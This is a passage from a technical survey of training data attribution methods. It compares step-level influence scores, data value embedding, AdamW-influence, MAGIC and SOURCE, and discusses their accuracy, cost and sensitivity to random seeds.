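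embedding_s(z) = η_s g_z − η_s Σ (g_j · g_z) embedding(j), summing over all later uses j.

The approximation is common for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models. It would fail for the toy loss, where at update 3 the squared gradient is 16 but the curvature is 1.

The sum explains why similar data later in the run reduce an earlier example's score. Wang and colleagues give the case of an early document about quantum computing. If many documents on the subject follow, their gradients overlap with the early document's, and the sum removes much of its effect, since the model would have learned the material anyway. If few follow, the early document keeps most of its influence. Wang and colleagues distinguish this loss of influence, after which the model may still know the material but no longer because of that document, from *catastrophic forgetting*, in which later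 training erases something the model had learned.

Later examples can erode the earlier one's effect whether or not they agree with it. Reversing the direction of g_j leaves the product (g_j · g_z) g_j unchanged, so text that pushes the model the opposite way erodes the earlier effect just as much. In the toy run, the 0 at update 3 halves the shift from the first 8, as an 8 there would have done.

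The calculation starts at the last update, where the embedding is η_T g_z, and works backward. A single running matrix holds the combined effect of all later uses, so they don't have to be processed one by one. The calculation requires the gradient of every use, which Wang and colleagues record in compressed form during training. They multiply each gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter vector that roughly preserves dot products. In their comparison of resource use, this vector has length 1,024. They also treat each layer separately, which saves computation but ignores interactions between layers.

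A long run still requires a long backward calculation, which Wang and colleagues shorten with *influence checkpointing*. The product of factors in the embedding can be split at any update, so they choose several evenly spaced points in the run, work backward from all of them in parallel and combine the results. Together with saved copies of the model, the intermediate results also show how much influence one use of an example had at each of those points. This fills in entries across a row of the grid from the first section, not just the entry in the last column.

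#### Accuracy and cost

Wang and colleagues checked the scores on a small network that they trained on handwritten digits with plain SGD for three epochs. In one test they dropped an example from only the last epoch. In another they dropped it from all three and added up its embeddings to predict the effect. The predictions correlated strongly with the reruns in both tests. Influence functions, which don't distinguish between the two removals, correlated very weakly with the reruns.

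The single-epoch test is fairly easy, because less than an epoch of training follows a use in the last epoch, so errors have less time to build up. It provides little evidence about uses that come many thousands of updates before the end of training. The method also assumes SGD, although Deng and colleagues have since derived a version for AdamW, a common variant of Adam.

Wang and colleagues also studied GPT-2 trained for three epochs on Wikipedia text, using an exact copy of a training passage about a military video game as the target. The original passage scored highest after the second and third epochs, as one would expect, but after the first epoch a passage about the history of war ranked higher. They suggest this is because the original appeared at a point in the first epoch when uses had little lasting effect. This is plausible, but without a rerun we can't rule out an error in the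 estimate.

They compared their method's computing requirements with those of LoGRA, an efficient implementation of influence functions, on a 410-million-parameter language model they had trained on 1% of the Pile.

| | LoGRA | Data value embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Disk space | 170 GB | 171 GB |
| Peak memory while recording gradients in training | – | 64.6 GB |
| Peak memory while preparing scores afterward | 63.6 GB | 0.84 GB |
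| Training examples prepared per second | 41.6 | 667.5 |
| Examples scored per second for a target | 640 | 640 |

The 16-fold difference in speed arises because LoGRA recomputes the gradient of every training example on the finished model, while data value embedding reuses gradients recorded during training. Data value embedding therefore requires the recording to be set up before training starts. LoGRA can be used without such a record, provided the training data are still available.

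### Adding up repeated uses

Hara and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both estimate the effect of removing an example entirely by adding up the scores of its uses. This kind of sum is almost exactly right when the weight of every use is reduced by a small fraction. But removal is a large change, and the effect of removing one use then depends on the removal of the others.

In the toy run, the remaining shifts from removing each 8 alone add up to −0.5 − 3 = −3.5, but removing both takes θ from 5 to 1, a shift of −4. The totals differ because update 4 halves the shift from the first removal, from −1 to −0.5, only if the second 8 is present. Without the second 8, update 4 does nothing and that shift stays at −1.

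Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulative SGD Influence Estimation for Data Attribution*, correct for this. Whenever a batch would have contained the removed example, they take the example's own curvature H_z out of the batch's curvature, so that the factor becomes

I − η_t H_t + η_t H_z.

At update 4 of the toy run, this factor is 1 instead of 0.5, and the total shift is exactly −4. The score is still too low, at 12 instead of 20, because the target loss isn't linear.

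The correction is small when the batch is large, because one of 100 similar examples contributes only about a hundredth of the curvature. It is also small when the learning rate is low. Simple sums should therefore work reasonably well over a few epochs with large batches, and get worse as training repeats the example more times. If training uses a document only once, the correction doesn't apply.

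The experiments in Shi and colleagues' paper broadly fit this picture. They trained a small network on newsgroup posts for 40 epochs and measured what fraction of the true top 10% of examples also appeared in the estimated top 10%. With simple sums, this fraction fell from 0.82 after two epochs to below 0.7 near the end, whereas with the correction it stayed above 0.8. But they chose these settings because the results were most pronounced there. In their standard comparison on uncorrupted data, the correction raised Kendall's tau for neural networks only from 0.41 to 0.42 on income records, from 0.22 to 0.26 on newsgroup posts and from 0.40 to 0.41 on digits.

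They also added the correction to data value embedding and tested it on handwritten digits. Kendall's tau with the true ranking was as follows:

| Epochs | TracIn | Data value embedding | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 32 | −0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

TracIn does well in short training but collapses by 32 epochs, presumably because it doesn't account for how later updates change the effect of an early use. Correcting for these updates improves data value embedding at every training length, but its accuracy still declines as training gets longer, so most of that decline must have another cause.

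The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Without the correction, one backward pass can serve every example because the same factors apply to all of them. The correction gives each example its own sequence of factors, so each needs its own calculation. This multiplies the computation by the number of training examples, which is manageable for the 400 examples in most of Shi and colleagues' tests but not for a language model's training data. To reduce the computation, they suggest options such as using only the most important layers or applying the correction at random half of the time.

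Hara and colleagues had tried a shortcut in the other direction, scoring only the uses in the last epoch. When they used the scores to clean two image datasets, the shortcut worked about as well as tracing all 20 epochs. But in the main comparison, they left the selected images out of only the last epoch of the new run. This fairly tests whether an image's last use does harm, but it provides little evidence about its uses in the other 19 epochs.

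### Differentiating through the whole run

Another approach treats all of training as one long calculation and differentiates the final loss with respect to each example's weight. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) did this in *HYDRA* by updating the derivative along with the parameters at each step. The Hessian made this slow, so they also offered a version that sets the Hessian to zero, which was 971 times as fast in one experiment.

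But the Hessian makes old shifts fade. Without it, only weight decay, a routine shrinking of all the parameters during training, reduces them. In the toy run, which has no weight decay, the first 8 would score 12 instead of 1.5 and overtake the last 8, which scores 9. In the HyDRA experiments, the fast and full versions were highly correlated, so the shortcut may be acceptable for ranking whole examples, but it is a poor choice for comparing early uses with late ones.

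*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) keeps the Hessian and computes the derivative exactly. Its algorithm, REPLAY, goes backward through the run and holds only a few saved states at a time. This saves memory but adds about T log T training steps to the original T. The method also handles Adam by treating the optimiser's running averages as part of the state that each update changes.

MAGIC gives each example one weight, so if an image appears in 20 epochs, the same weight controls all 20 appearances. However, the algorithm calculates how much of the derivative passes through each update before adding these parts together. With the sign reversed, an example's part at one update is a score for that single use, and for plain SGD this score equals SGD-influence. Step-level scores would therefore require almost nothing extra except the space to store them, but Ilyas and Engstrom evaluate only the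 sums.

"Exact" refers to the derivative, which describes tiny changes in weight. For the two eights in the toy run, MAGIC would predict an effect of 1.5 + 9 = 10.5, but removing both raises the loss by 20. In larger datasets, where each example matters less, the predictions can be very accurate. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the training data, retrained with all other randomness fixed, and compared the actual losses with the predictions. With 1% of the data removed, the rank correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 0.97 for the language model Gemma-2B fine-tuned on instructions. The best earlier method reached about 0.25 on the images, and earlier methods did no better than guessing on the language model. MAGIC's accuracy declined as they removed more of the data, up to 20%.

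In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) measured MAGIC again over several training runs. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a small language model fine-tuned on children's stories, it was above 0.99 in both cases. All of these tests removed examples from all of the training being studied and measured the combined effect of many removals. They are good evidence that derivatives through a run can predict the effect of changing the data, but they don't directly check the score for one use of an example at one update.

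This accuracy requires a separate backward pass for every target, and each pass takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. That can be practical for a single target, which took 15 minutes on one A100 processor for CIFAR-10, but 500 targets require 500 passes. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues reduce the number by running passes on combinations of targets and reconstructing the individual scores from the results. With 50 passes for 500 targets, their best method reached a correlation of only 0.34 on CIFAR-10 and 0.39 on the stories, again with 1% of the data removed. With 100 passes, it reached 0.45 and 0.55.

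MAGIC also requires training to be *smooth*, meaning that a small change in an example's weight changes the derivative only a little. Ilyas and Engstrom say that many standard training procedures aren't smooth and that finding a smooth variation can take work. A simple remedy is to train for a few hundred updates first and treat the result as the starting point, but the method then can't assign any credit to the examples used in those updates.

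## How accurate are step-level scores, and are they equally accurate early and late?

The direct way to test a step-level score is to measure TSLOO by repeating the rest of training without that one use of the example. Deng and colleagues did this in four settings, with runs short enough to repeat many times, and sorted the scores' errors by source.

*Config-level* error occurs when the formula describes a training procedure with a different optimiser, batches or learning-rate schedule, for example, from the one actually used. Replaying the training log corrects the batches and schedule, but correcting for the optimiser requires a new derivation. *Algorithm-level* error comes from approximations that save computation, mainly the assumption that the effect of a change is proportional to its size. *System-level* error comes from rounding and from small variations in how graphics processors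 repeat the same calculation. It also affects the reruns, so a better formula can't remove it, but it was small in these experiments.

### Why an SGD formula fails for AdamW

SGD-influence and data value embedding both start from the fact that dropping an example from an SGD update shifts the parameters by exactly η times that example's gradient. This isn't true of AdamW, whose step is roughly η m/√v, where m and v are running averages of the gradient and its square. Dropping an example changes both averages, which also affects later updates.

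Suppose a parameter's gradient has been 1 for a long time, so m and v are both 1 and each update moves the parameter by η. Then an unusual example in one batch raises the gradient to 10 for a single update. With the common settings β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, m rises to 1.9 and v to 1.099, and the parameter moves by 1.81η. Fifty updates later, m is almost back to 1, but v is still about 1.094, so each update moves the parameter by only 0.96η.

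If the gradient stays at 1 and we ignore weight decay, the example first moves the parameter ahead of where it would have been without it. After about 200 updates the lead is gone, and in the long run the parameter ends up about 39η behind. The SGD formula predicts a permanent lead of 9η, so it gets both the size and the direction of the long-run effect wrong. Many training runs clip large gradients, which would reduce the effect.

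Deng and colleagues' method, *AdamW-influence*, follows three shifts instead of one. Write δθ, δm and δv for the changes in the parameters and the two averages when example z drops out. If g is the batch gradient and g_z is the example's share of it, then at the update that used z

δm = −(1 − β₁) g_z and δv = −2(1 − β₂) g g_z,

with all products taken entry by entry. At later updates the batch is the same in both runs, but its gradient differs by about Hδθ because the parameters differ. The averages therefore change as follows:

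δm ← β₁ δm + (1 − β₁) Hδθ

δv ← β₂ δv + 2(1 − β₂) g (Hδθ).

At every update, including the first, the parameter shift becomes

δθ ← (1 − ηλ) δθ − η [δm/A − m δv/(2√v A²)],

where A = √v + ε and λ is the strength of weight decay. (These formulas leave out a correction that Adam applies to both averages early in training.) As before, the score is the dot product of the final δθ with the target's gradient.

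A single backward calculation can again serve every use, but it takes about three times as much memory and computation as the SGD version. The random compression that Wang and colleagues use for gradients doesn't work with AdamW, because it mixes parameters and AdamW rescales each one separately. Deng and colleagues instead keep a random subset of the parameters, and for language models they average the results over ten subsets.

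The method is still an approximation. In the example above, the formula gives δv as −0.18, but the true change is −0.099. *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW* (Liu and Li, 2026) gives the exact expression, which includes an extra term, (1 − β₂) g_z², equal to 0.081 here. This term is small when no single example dominates the batch.

### Agreement with reruns

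In each setting, Deng and colleagues picked 50 or 200 training examples at random, reran training for each, and computed the rank correlation between the scores and the true effects. All runs in this table used AdamW.

| Model and data | Updates in the run | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, digits | 78 | 10⁻³ | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Fully connected network, digits | 78 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.72 | 0.79 |
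| Convolutional network, digits | 78 | 10⁻³ | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 78 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 48 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 48 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 64 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 64 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Scores are more accurate in every case when the formula matches the optimiser used in training, and the reverse test confirms that the match explains the improvement. When Deng and colleagues trained the fully connected network with SGD at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the SGD formula reached 0.94 and AdamW-influence only 0.45.

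But even the matched formula is accurate only at low learning rates, and every run in the table has fewer than 100 updates. The Llama run ended before its 100-update warmup was complete, so its actual learning rates were below the listed ones. By contrast, Wang and colleagues' GPT-2 pretraining runs lasted 20,000 updates at learning rates of up to 6 × 10⁻⁴. The results for GPT-2 and Llama support using step-level scores for short fine-tuning runs at low learning rates. They don't show whether a score can follow one document through a full pretraining run, and the trend in the table is discouraging.

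### Why early uses are harder to score

Two of the GPT-2 tests differ only in the amount of training data, and so in the number of updates. Going from 48 updates to 96 cut the correlation from 0.67 to 0.33 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, but only from 0.81 to 0.79 at 10⁻⁵. Each update after an example is used adds some error, because the formula treats a nonlinear response as linear. These errors are larger at higher learning rates and build up more when more updates remain.

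An example used near the start of training has the most updates after it. To see how much this matters, Deng and colleagues ranked examples from the same update against one another on the digit tasks. Agreement with the true ranking was better for updates closer to the end of training, and AdamW-influence was almost perfect for the last few updates at all three learning rates. Because the test compares only examples from the same update, the improvement can't come from a real change in examples' average score between early and late training.

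The toy run showed the opposite pattern: its error was largest on the last 8. This happened because all its error came from converting a shift in θ into a change in loss. In the networks that Deng and colleagues tested, this conversion added little error, and nearly all the error that remained under AdamW-influence came from estimating the shift.

This makes it hard to compare early and late data. Even if early and late uses had equally large effects, the early scores would be more spread out if their errors were larger, so a list of the most helpful and most harmful uses would contain too many early ones. Averaging over many uses would help if the errors cancelled, but they may be biased in one direction. For instance, an SGD formula applied to an AdamW run ignores lasting changes in v, which have the most time to affect training after an early use. A curve of average score against time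 of use may therefore partly reflect how the estimator's error changes over the run.

### Effects that arrive late

Measuring only the immediate effect, as local credit does, avoids the accumulated error but misses the part of the effect that AdamW delays. Liu and Li studied this delay for whole batches. They started two runs from the same state, used a different gradient in each for one update, and then gave both the same batches. In simulations with quadratic losses, they also changed the parameters, m or v separately. A change to the parameters alone had its largest effect on the test loss about 6 updates later, a change to m after about 16, and a change to v after about 26.

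Liu and Li ranked batches in two small image classifiers by their largest effect over the next 12 updates. The exact effect after one update had a correlation of about 0.55 with this ranking in both networks. A linear estimate that followed the parameters and both averages had a correlation of 0.89 in one network and 0.76 in the other. For Pythia language models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the estimate's correlation was between 0.71 and 0.83 over eight updates, and it got the direction of the largest effect right for 65 of 72 batches. Liu and Li obtained the language-model estimates from runs with very small changes to the gradient, not from a formula, so these results are evidence that the response is close to linear over a few updates, but not that a practical scoring method would be as accurate.

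Liu and Li also derived an exact expression for the error of the linear estimate. Later updates carry earlier errors forward by the same rule as the effect itself, so the errors tend to grow when the effect does. Abrupt changes inside the network add to the error. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero unless their input is positive, and a small shift in the parameters can switch some of them on or off. In a smooth network, halving the change to the gradient cut the error to about a quarter of its size throughout. In a ReLU network, it did the same after one update, but after twelve it cut the error only to about 46% of its size. A single example in a large batch changes the gradient only slightly, but the estimate of its effect many updates later may still be inaccurate.

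### Flagging unreliable scores

Measuring the error of a score exactly requires the rerun that the score is supposed to replace. Deng and colleagues offer a cheaper *error proxy*, calculated from the original run. For parameter i, the error that each later update adds is roughly proportional to

η [‖δθ‖²/√v_i + (Hδθ)_i²/v_i],

where δθ is the estimated shift at that point and ‖δθ‖² is the sum of its squared entries. The first term reflects changes in curvature as the parameters move, and the second comes from the squared gradients in AdamW. Adding these amounts over the remaining updates gives the proxy. A use scores high if its estimated shift is large and lasts a long time, which is when a straight-line approximation is least trustworthy.

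In each of four digit-recognition runs, the rank correlation between the proxy and the true error across all 4,992 training examples was between 0.83 and 0.89. This is strong enough to flag doubtful scores. However, the proxy ranks errors but does not estimate their size, and it predicts the error in the parameter shift, not in the effect on a particular target. The correlation also pools uses of examples from the whole run, so part of it may reflect how many updates remained after each use.

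### Choosing data a few updates ahead

Deng and colleagues mainly use their method to choose data during training. At each update they draw a set of candidates, estimate how much each would lower the validation loss K updates later, and train on the best. With K = 0, the estimate includes only the immediate effect. A larger K includes more of the delayed effect but also adds more error.

If this account is right, the best K should be larger at low learning rates, where errors build up slowly. They tried K = 2, 5, 10 and 25 on the digit task, keeping 32 of 64 candidates each time. The best K was 5 at a learning rate of 10⁻², 10 at 10⁻³ and 25 at 10⁻⁴. Since 25 was the largest K they tried, the best value at 10⁻⁴ may be higher.

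They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B with K = 2, keeping half the candidates, and measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Choosing data during training gave a test perplexity of 1.89 with AdamW-influence and 2.03 with the SGD formula. Scoring the data over a complete run and then retraining from scratch on the best half gave 1.96. When they kept 80% of the candidates, choosing during training was no longer clearly better than scoring a complete run first (1.933 against 1.939).

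Deng and colleagues attribute the advantage of short horizons to their smaller errors. That is plausible, but poor transfer between runs could also contribute. Selection during training uses scores for the current model, whereas the other method applies scores from one run to a different run, and even perfectly accurate scores might transfer badly.

The formula that matches the optimiser is also not always the best one for choosing data. In *OptiSelect*, Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi (2026) pretrained models with 124 million and 720 million parameters using five optimisers. Scores based on AdamW worked best even when the model trained with Muon, an optimiser that transforms each layer's update as a whole matrix. They attribute this to how clearly the scores separate the candidates. In their analysis, keeping the top-scoring half lowers the loss in one update more than a random choice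 would, by about 0.8 standard deviations of the scores, so selection gains little when all candidates score nearly the same. Good selection results are therefore only indirect evidence that individual scores are accurate.

### Would the effect recur in another run?

TSLOO has a definite value for one run because it holds everything else in that run fixed. But someone deciding what to train on next, or how much a document is worth, needs to know whether the document would have the same effect with different starting parameters or a different data order. A number called the *seed* sets these random choices.

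*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) includes this variation in its definition of influence. Training on a dataset many times with different seeds gives a distribution of models, and an example's influence is the change in that distribution when the example is removed. One can measure the change in the average outcome, the change in variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the outcomes with the example would have to move to match those without it. These measures can rank examples differently. In a small regression problem, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another hardly moved the average but made the predictions much more variable.

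Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that fixing the seed doesn't solve the problem, because training can be chaotic. A tiny change in the data may grow until the model ends up in a different region of parameter space, where derivatives taken along the original run don't predict its behavior. Removing an example can also shift all the later examples into different batches. TSLOO avoids this second problem by leaving the other batches unchanged, but chaotic training can still affect it.

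An experiment compared the two approaches by removing 5,000 images from CIFAR-10 and retraining an image classifier. For each seed, the images were chosen using influence scores either from the model trained with that seed or averaged over ten models. The averaged scores gave better accuracy overall, even though they weren't tailored to the particular run. This suggests that much of what looks specific to one run has no practical use, at least when removing thousands of examples at once. However, the experiment scored each image as a whole rather than each use of it during training.

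Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove that timing can stop mattering when SGD's learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace and the run settles into a minimum. Under some further conditions, the score from differentiating through the whole run then approaches the ordinary influence function, except for a part in completely flat directions. That part can depend on the order of training. In a regression on the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two kinds of score reached about 0.9 late in training. Language models usually stop training well before they settle, so they may not come near this limit.

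### How large is the noise?

Most measurements of seed noise are for removing an example entirely. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) compared leave-one-out scores between pairs of runs that differed in starting parameters, data order or batch size. None of the average correlations was above 0.15.

In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) used very small training sets to test whether average effects differed from zero. A low p-value means that noise alone would rarely produce such a large average effect. For 150 images of digits, the average p-value was 0.33 when the starting parameters varied and 0.025 when only the data order varied. For 500 CIFAR-10 images, the corresponding values were 0.69 and 0.49. Some pairs of training and test images showed a stable effect, but they were rare.

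Noise from the random seed can be large even when much more of the data changes. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) trained models on hundreds of random halves of three datasets, with 20 or 40 seeds for each half. On CIFAR-10, the variance between seeds was 3.43 times the variance due to the choice of half. The ratio was 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and 0.19 for BERT, an older language model, on a question-answering task.

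This noise also makes attribution methods look worse than they are. If the ratio is λ and we average R runs for each half, the expected correlation is the true correlation divided by √(1 + λ/R). On CIFAR-10, a perfect method would reach a correlation of only about 0.48 with one run per half and 0.77 with five.

The problem is far worse for single examples. If the effects of individual images simply add up, the variance between random halves of 50,000 images is 12,500 times the variance between single images, so with independent seeds the noise variance would be about 43,000 times the signal. Bae and colleagues likewise found that their measure of accuracy dropped sharply when they removed only one example.

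Using the same seed with and without the example reduces the noise while the two runs stay close. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) did this for GPT-2 on 1,024 pieces of Wikipedia text. They removed 50 pieces one at a time and repeated everything with 50 seeds, which took 2,550 training runs. Scores from two influence-function methods had rank correlations of 0.36 and 0.40 with the effects of removal, averaged over seeds. It is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the methods and how much from noise that 50 seeds didn't average out.

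Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that leave-one-out effects are "not broken, just noisy". In their test, scores from individual runs had a correlation near zero with the true effects, but a clear relationship appeared when they averaged both the scores and the effects over many seeds. Averaging is a problem for step-level scores, though, because an example has no fixed time of use if the data order varies freely. To score an example at step s, we would have to keep it at that step, vary everything else, and average the effect of dropping that one use.

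The closest measurement is from Liu and Li, who kept the model and the changed batch fixed but drew 32 different sequences of later batches. They ranked batches by the size of their largest effect. In two image classifiers, the ranking from a single sequence typically correlated at about 0.86 with the ranking averaged over all 32, so the effect depended much more on the batch and the current model than on the later batches. But they followed whole batches for only 12 updates and ignored whether the effect was good or bad. The result makes short-horizon scores more credible, but no one has measured whether a single early use of an example has a stable effect on the finished model.

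## When can steps be grouped into segments or whole training stages?

A score for a single use of an example tends to get less accurate as more updates follow that use, and unrolling needs the parameters from every update. Treating the run as a few long segments instead of thousands of single updates reduces both problems, but the scores no longer distinguish between uses within the same segment.

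### SOURCE

Bae and colleagues' SOURCE method divides a training run into consecutive segments and assumes that the average curvature and each example's average gradient stay constant within each segment. It also averages over the random choice of batches. It therefore estimates the effect of removing an example from a segment under a typical data order, which doesn't require knowing which step used the example.

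Suppose segment ℓ has K_ℓ updates, an average learning rate η_ℓ and an average Hessian H_ℓ of the training loss. Let g_ℓ be the average gradient of example z in that segment, and N the number of training examples. If every example is equally likely to enter a batch, removing z shifts the parameters by η_ℓ g_ℓ/N per update on average. Each later update in the segment multiplies this shift by I − η_ℓ H_ℓ, as in unrolling. Adding up the shifts as a geometric series, and replacing the repeated multiplication with an exponential, gives the total shift at the end of the segment:

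r_ℓ = (1/N) [I − exp(−η_ℓ K_ℓ H_ℓ)] H_ℓ⁻¹ g_ℓ.

Every later segment m then multiplies this shift by

S_m = exp(−η_m K_m H_m).

With L segments in all, the score is

score = ∇L(θ_T, target) · Σ S_L ⋯ S_{ℓ+1} r_ℓ, summing over ℓ from 1 to L.

The exponential of a matrix acts on each direction separately. Where the curvature is h, it multiplies a shift by e^(−ηKh).

For one parameter with a learning rate of 0.1, a curvature of 1 and a segment of 50 updates, SOURCE predicts that e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.0067 of an earlier shift survives. The exact product, 0.9⁵⁰, is 0.0052. This error is large in relative terms but rarely matters, because almost nothing survives either way. In a flat direction, where most of the shift survives, the two figures agree closely. The new shifts in this table are in units of g/N:

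| | Curvature 1 | Curvature 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an earlier shift that survives, exact | 0.0052 | 0.951 |
| Share that survives, SOURCE | 0.0067 | 0.951 |
| New shift built up in the segment, exact | 0.995 | 4.88 |
| New shift, SOURCE | 0.993 | 4.88 |
| New shift, influence function | 1 | 100 |

The exponential is accurate only when the learning rate times the curvature is small. In the toy run this product is 0.5, and three updates shrink a shift to 0.125 of its original size, whereas the exponential gives 0.22.

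The last row shows the error from using an influence function to describe a run that stopped early. Fifty updates are enough to reach the optimum in the steep direction but not in the flat one, where the formula gives a shift about 20 times too large.

With a single segment, SOURCE nearly reduces to an influence function. The factor (1 − e^(−ηKh))/h behaves much like 1/(h + λ) with λ = 1/(ηK), which is the influence-function formula with *damping*. Damping adds a constant, here λ, to the curvature to keep the inverse stable. People usually choose this constant by hand, but in SOURCE it follows from the learning rate and the length of training. If every update is its own segment, r_ℓ is roughly η_ℓ g_ℓ/N and S_ℓ is roughly I − η_ℓ H_ℓ, which gives full unrolling averaged over data orders.

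In most of their experiments, Bae and colleagues saved six checkpoints, divided the run into three equal segments (early, middle and late) and averaged the gradients and curvature over the checkpoints in each. They approximated the curvature with EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and stores its steep and flat directions compactly. Scoring with six checkpoints takes about six times as much computation as an influence function with the same approximation. A faster version halves the computation by first averaging the parameters within each segment.

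SOURCE ignores the step at which training uses an example, so it gives identical copies of an example the same score. That is reasonable for an image that training uses in every epoch. For a document used only once, one would have to keep only the term for the segment in which it was used and replace N with the number of examples in that segment. Bae and colleagues make this adjustment when training has two stages with separate datasets.

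### How well SOURCE predicts retraining

The main test compares the scores with the results of retraining on random halves of the data. One task used a small network trained for 20 epochs on about a tenth of FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. The rank correlations were as follows:

| Method | Scores from one run | Scores averaged over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| HyDRA, fast version | 0.16 | 0.17 |
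| TracIn-CP | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Influence functions | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE, averaged parameters | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

SOURCE also did best on most of the other tasks, including text classification and fine-tuning GPT-2. The exception was CIFAR-10 with scores averaged over ten runs. A single segment often worked well, but three usually worked better.

These models had trained almost to convergence, where influence functions should work best. Bae and colleagues also corrupted 30% of the labels in FashionMNIST and 30% of the target values in a regression dataset on concrete, then trained for only three epochs. Influence functions did worse than TracIn-CP in this test, and SOURCE still did best. This test combined corrupted data with short training, but another used short training alone. They trained linear and logistic regression models on uncorrupted data for three epochs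 and used SOURCE with one segment. SOURCE clearly beat influence functions at first, but the gap narrowed as training went on. The curvature never changes in linear regression, so the advantage there must come largely from accounting for unfinished training.

Bae and colleagues also trained models in two successive stages. In one experiment, a network trained for 20 epochs on digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, then for 10 epochs on digits rotated by 30 degrees. In the other, an image classifier trained for 30 epochs on cartoons, photos and sketches, then for 10 epochs on art paintings. The task was to predict how removing first-stage images would affect the final model on test images of the kind used in the second stage. They used two segments, split at the stage boundary, so the score is the shift from the first segment after the second segment has shrunk it. SOURCE with one run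 typically did better than the other methods with ten.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to influence functions, which had to treat both datasets as one pool. It is still the most direct evidence that the shrinking step works, because the removed images appeared only in the first stage. The single-stage tests removed examples from the whole run, so they don't check how SOURCE divides credit between early and late segments.

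Some of the remaining error comes from approximating inverse Hessian-vector products, not from the choice of segments. In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) refined the EK-FAC estimate with up to a few hundred further iterations. This improved both SOURCE and influence functions in almost every setting, with an especially large gain for an image classifier on CIFAR-10. A poor SOURCE score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the run needs more segments.

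### Where to cut

A segment boundary belongs wherever the gradients or curvature change sharply, and the start of a new dataset or objective is an obvious place. Within a single stage the choice is less clear, and dividing it into equal thirds is only a convention. Bae and colleagues warn that gradients and curvature may change drastically during a large language model's pretraining. They suggest placing boundaries automatically where they change, but leave this for future work. One could also place boundaries where the model's behaviour changes, if its development has distinct phases.

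Leaving out a cut can make the estimated effect wrong as well as hide detail. Suppose an example's gradient is 1 for 50 updates and −1 for the next 50, again with a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1. A single segment averages the gradients to zero before accounting for how much of each update's effect survives, so it gives the example no effect. But later updates erase almost all of the first half's effect and less of the second half's, so the true shift is −0.990 (in units of 1/N). With a cut in the middle, SOURCE gives −0.987.

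An example that helps early in a segment and does equal harm later has a correct total score near zero, just like an example that had no effect. That score is right for deciding whether to delete the example but misleading for deciding when to use it. Using more segments would separate the two effects, but it would require more checkpoints and make the averages within each segment noisier.

### From a fine-tuned model back to its pretraining data

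Before SOURCE, *Multi-Stage Influence Function* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2020) extended influence functions to pretraining followed by fine-tuning. In the simpler of its two cases, fine-tuning freezes the layers it inherits and trains only new ones on top. Removing a pretraining example shifts the inherited layers, which changes the best values for the new layers. Both changes affect the target loss, and calculus gives their combined effect.

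The calculation is harder if fine-tuning also updates the inherited layers. If the fine-tuning loss were strictly convex, training would reach the same minimum from any starting point, and the pretraining data would have no influence at all. In practice the starting point matters because fine-tuning tends to stop near it. Chen and colleagues represent this by adding a penalty to the fine-tuning loss that grows with the squared distance from the pretrained parameters. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, apply the same idea to every layer of a language model. With a penalty of strength α, their score is proportional to

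∇L(θ_ft, target)ᵀ (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ H_pre⁻¹ ∇L(θ_pre, z),

where θ_pre and θ_ft are the parameters after pretraining and fine-tuning, and H_pre and H_ft are the corresponding Hessians. Reading from the right, the first two factors give the shift in the pretrained model when z is absent. The next describes how much of that shift remains after fine-tuning.

The penalty, like the exponential in SOURCE, determines how much of a shift remains after fine-tuning. In a direction with curvature h, the remaining share is α/(h + α), if we include a constant factor that Bao and colleagues omit and that doesn't affect rankings. With α = 0.2, this share is 0.17 at curvature 1 and 0.95 at curvature 0.01. For 50 updates at a learning rate of 0.1, SOURCE gives 0.0067 and 0.95. SOURCE calculates the share from the learning rate and number of updates, whereas researchers have to choose α. At α = 0.0001, the largest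 value that Bao and colleagues used, only about 1% of the shift remains even at curvature 0.01.

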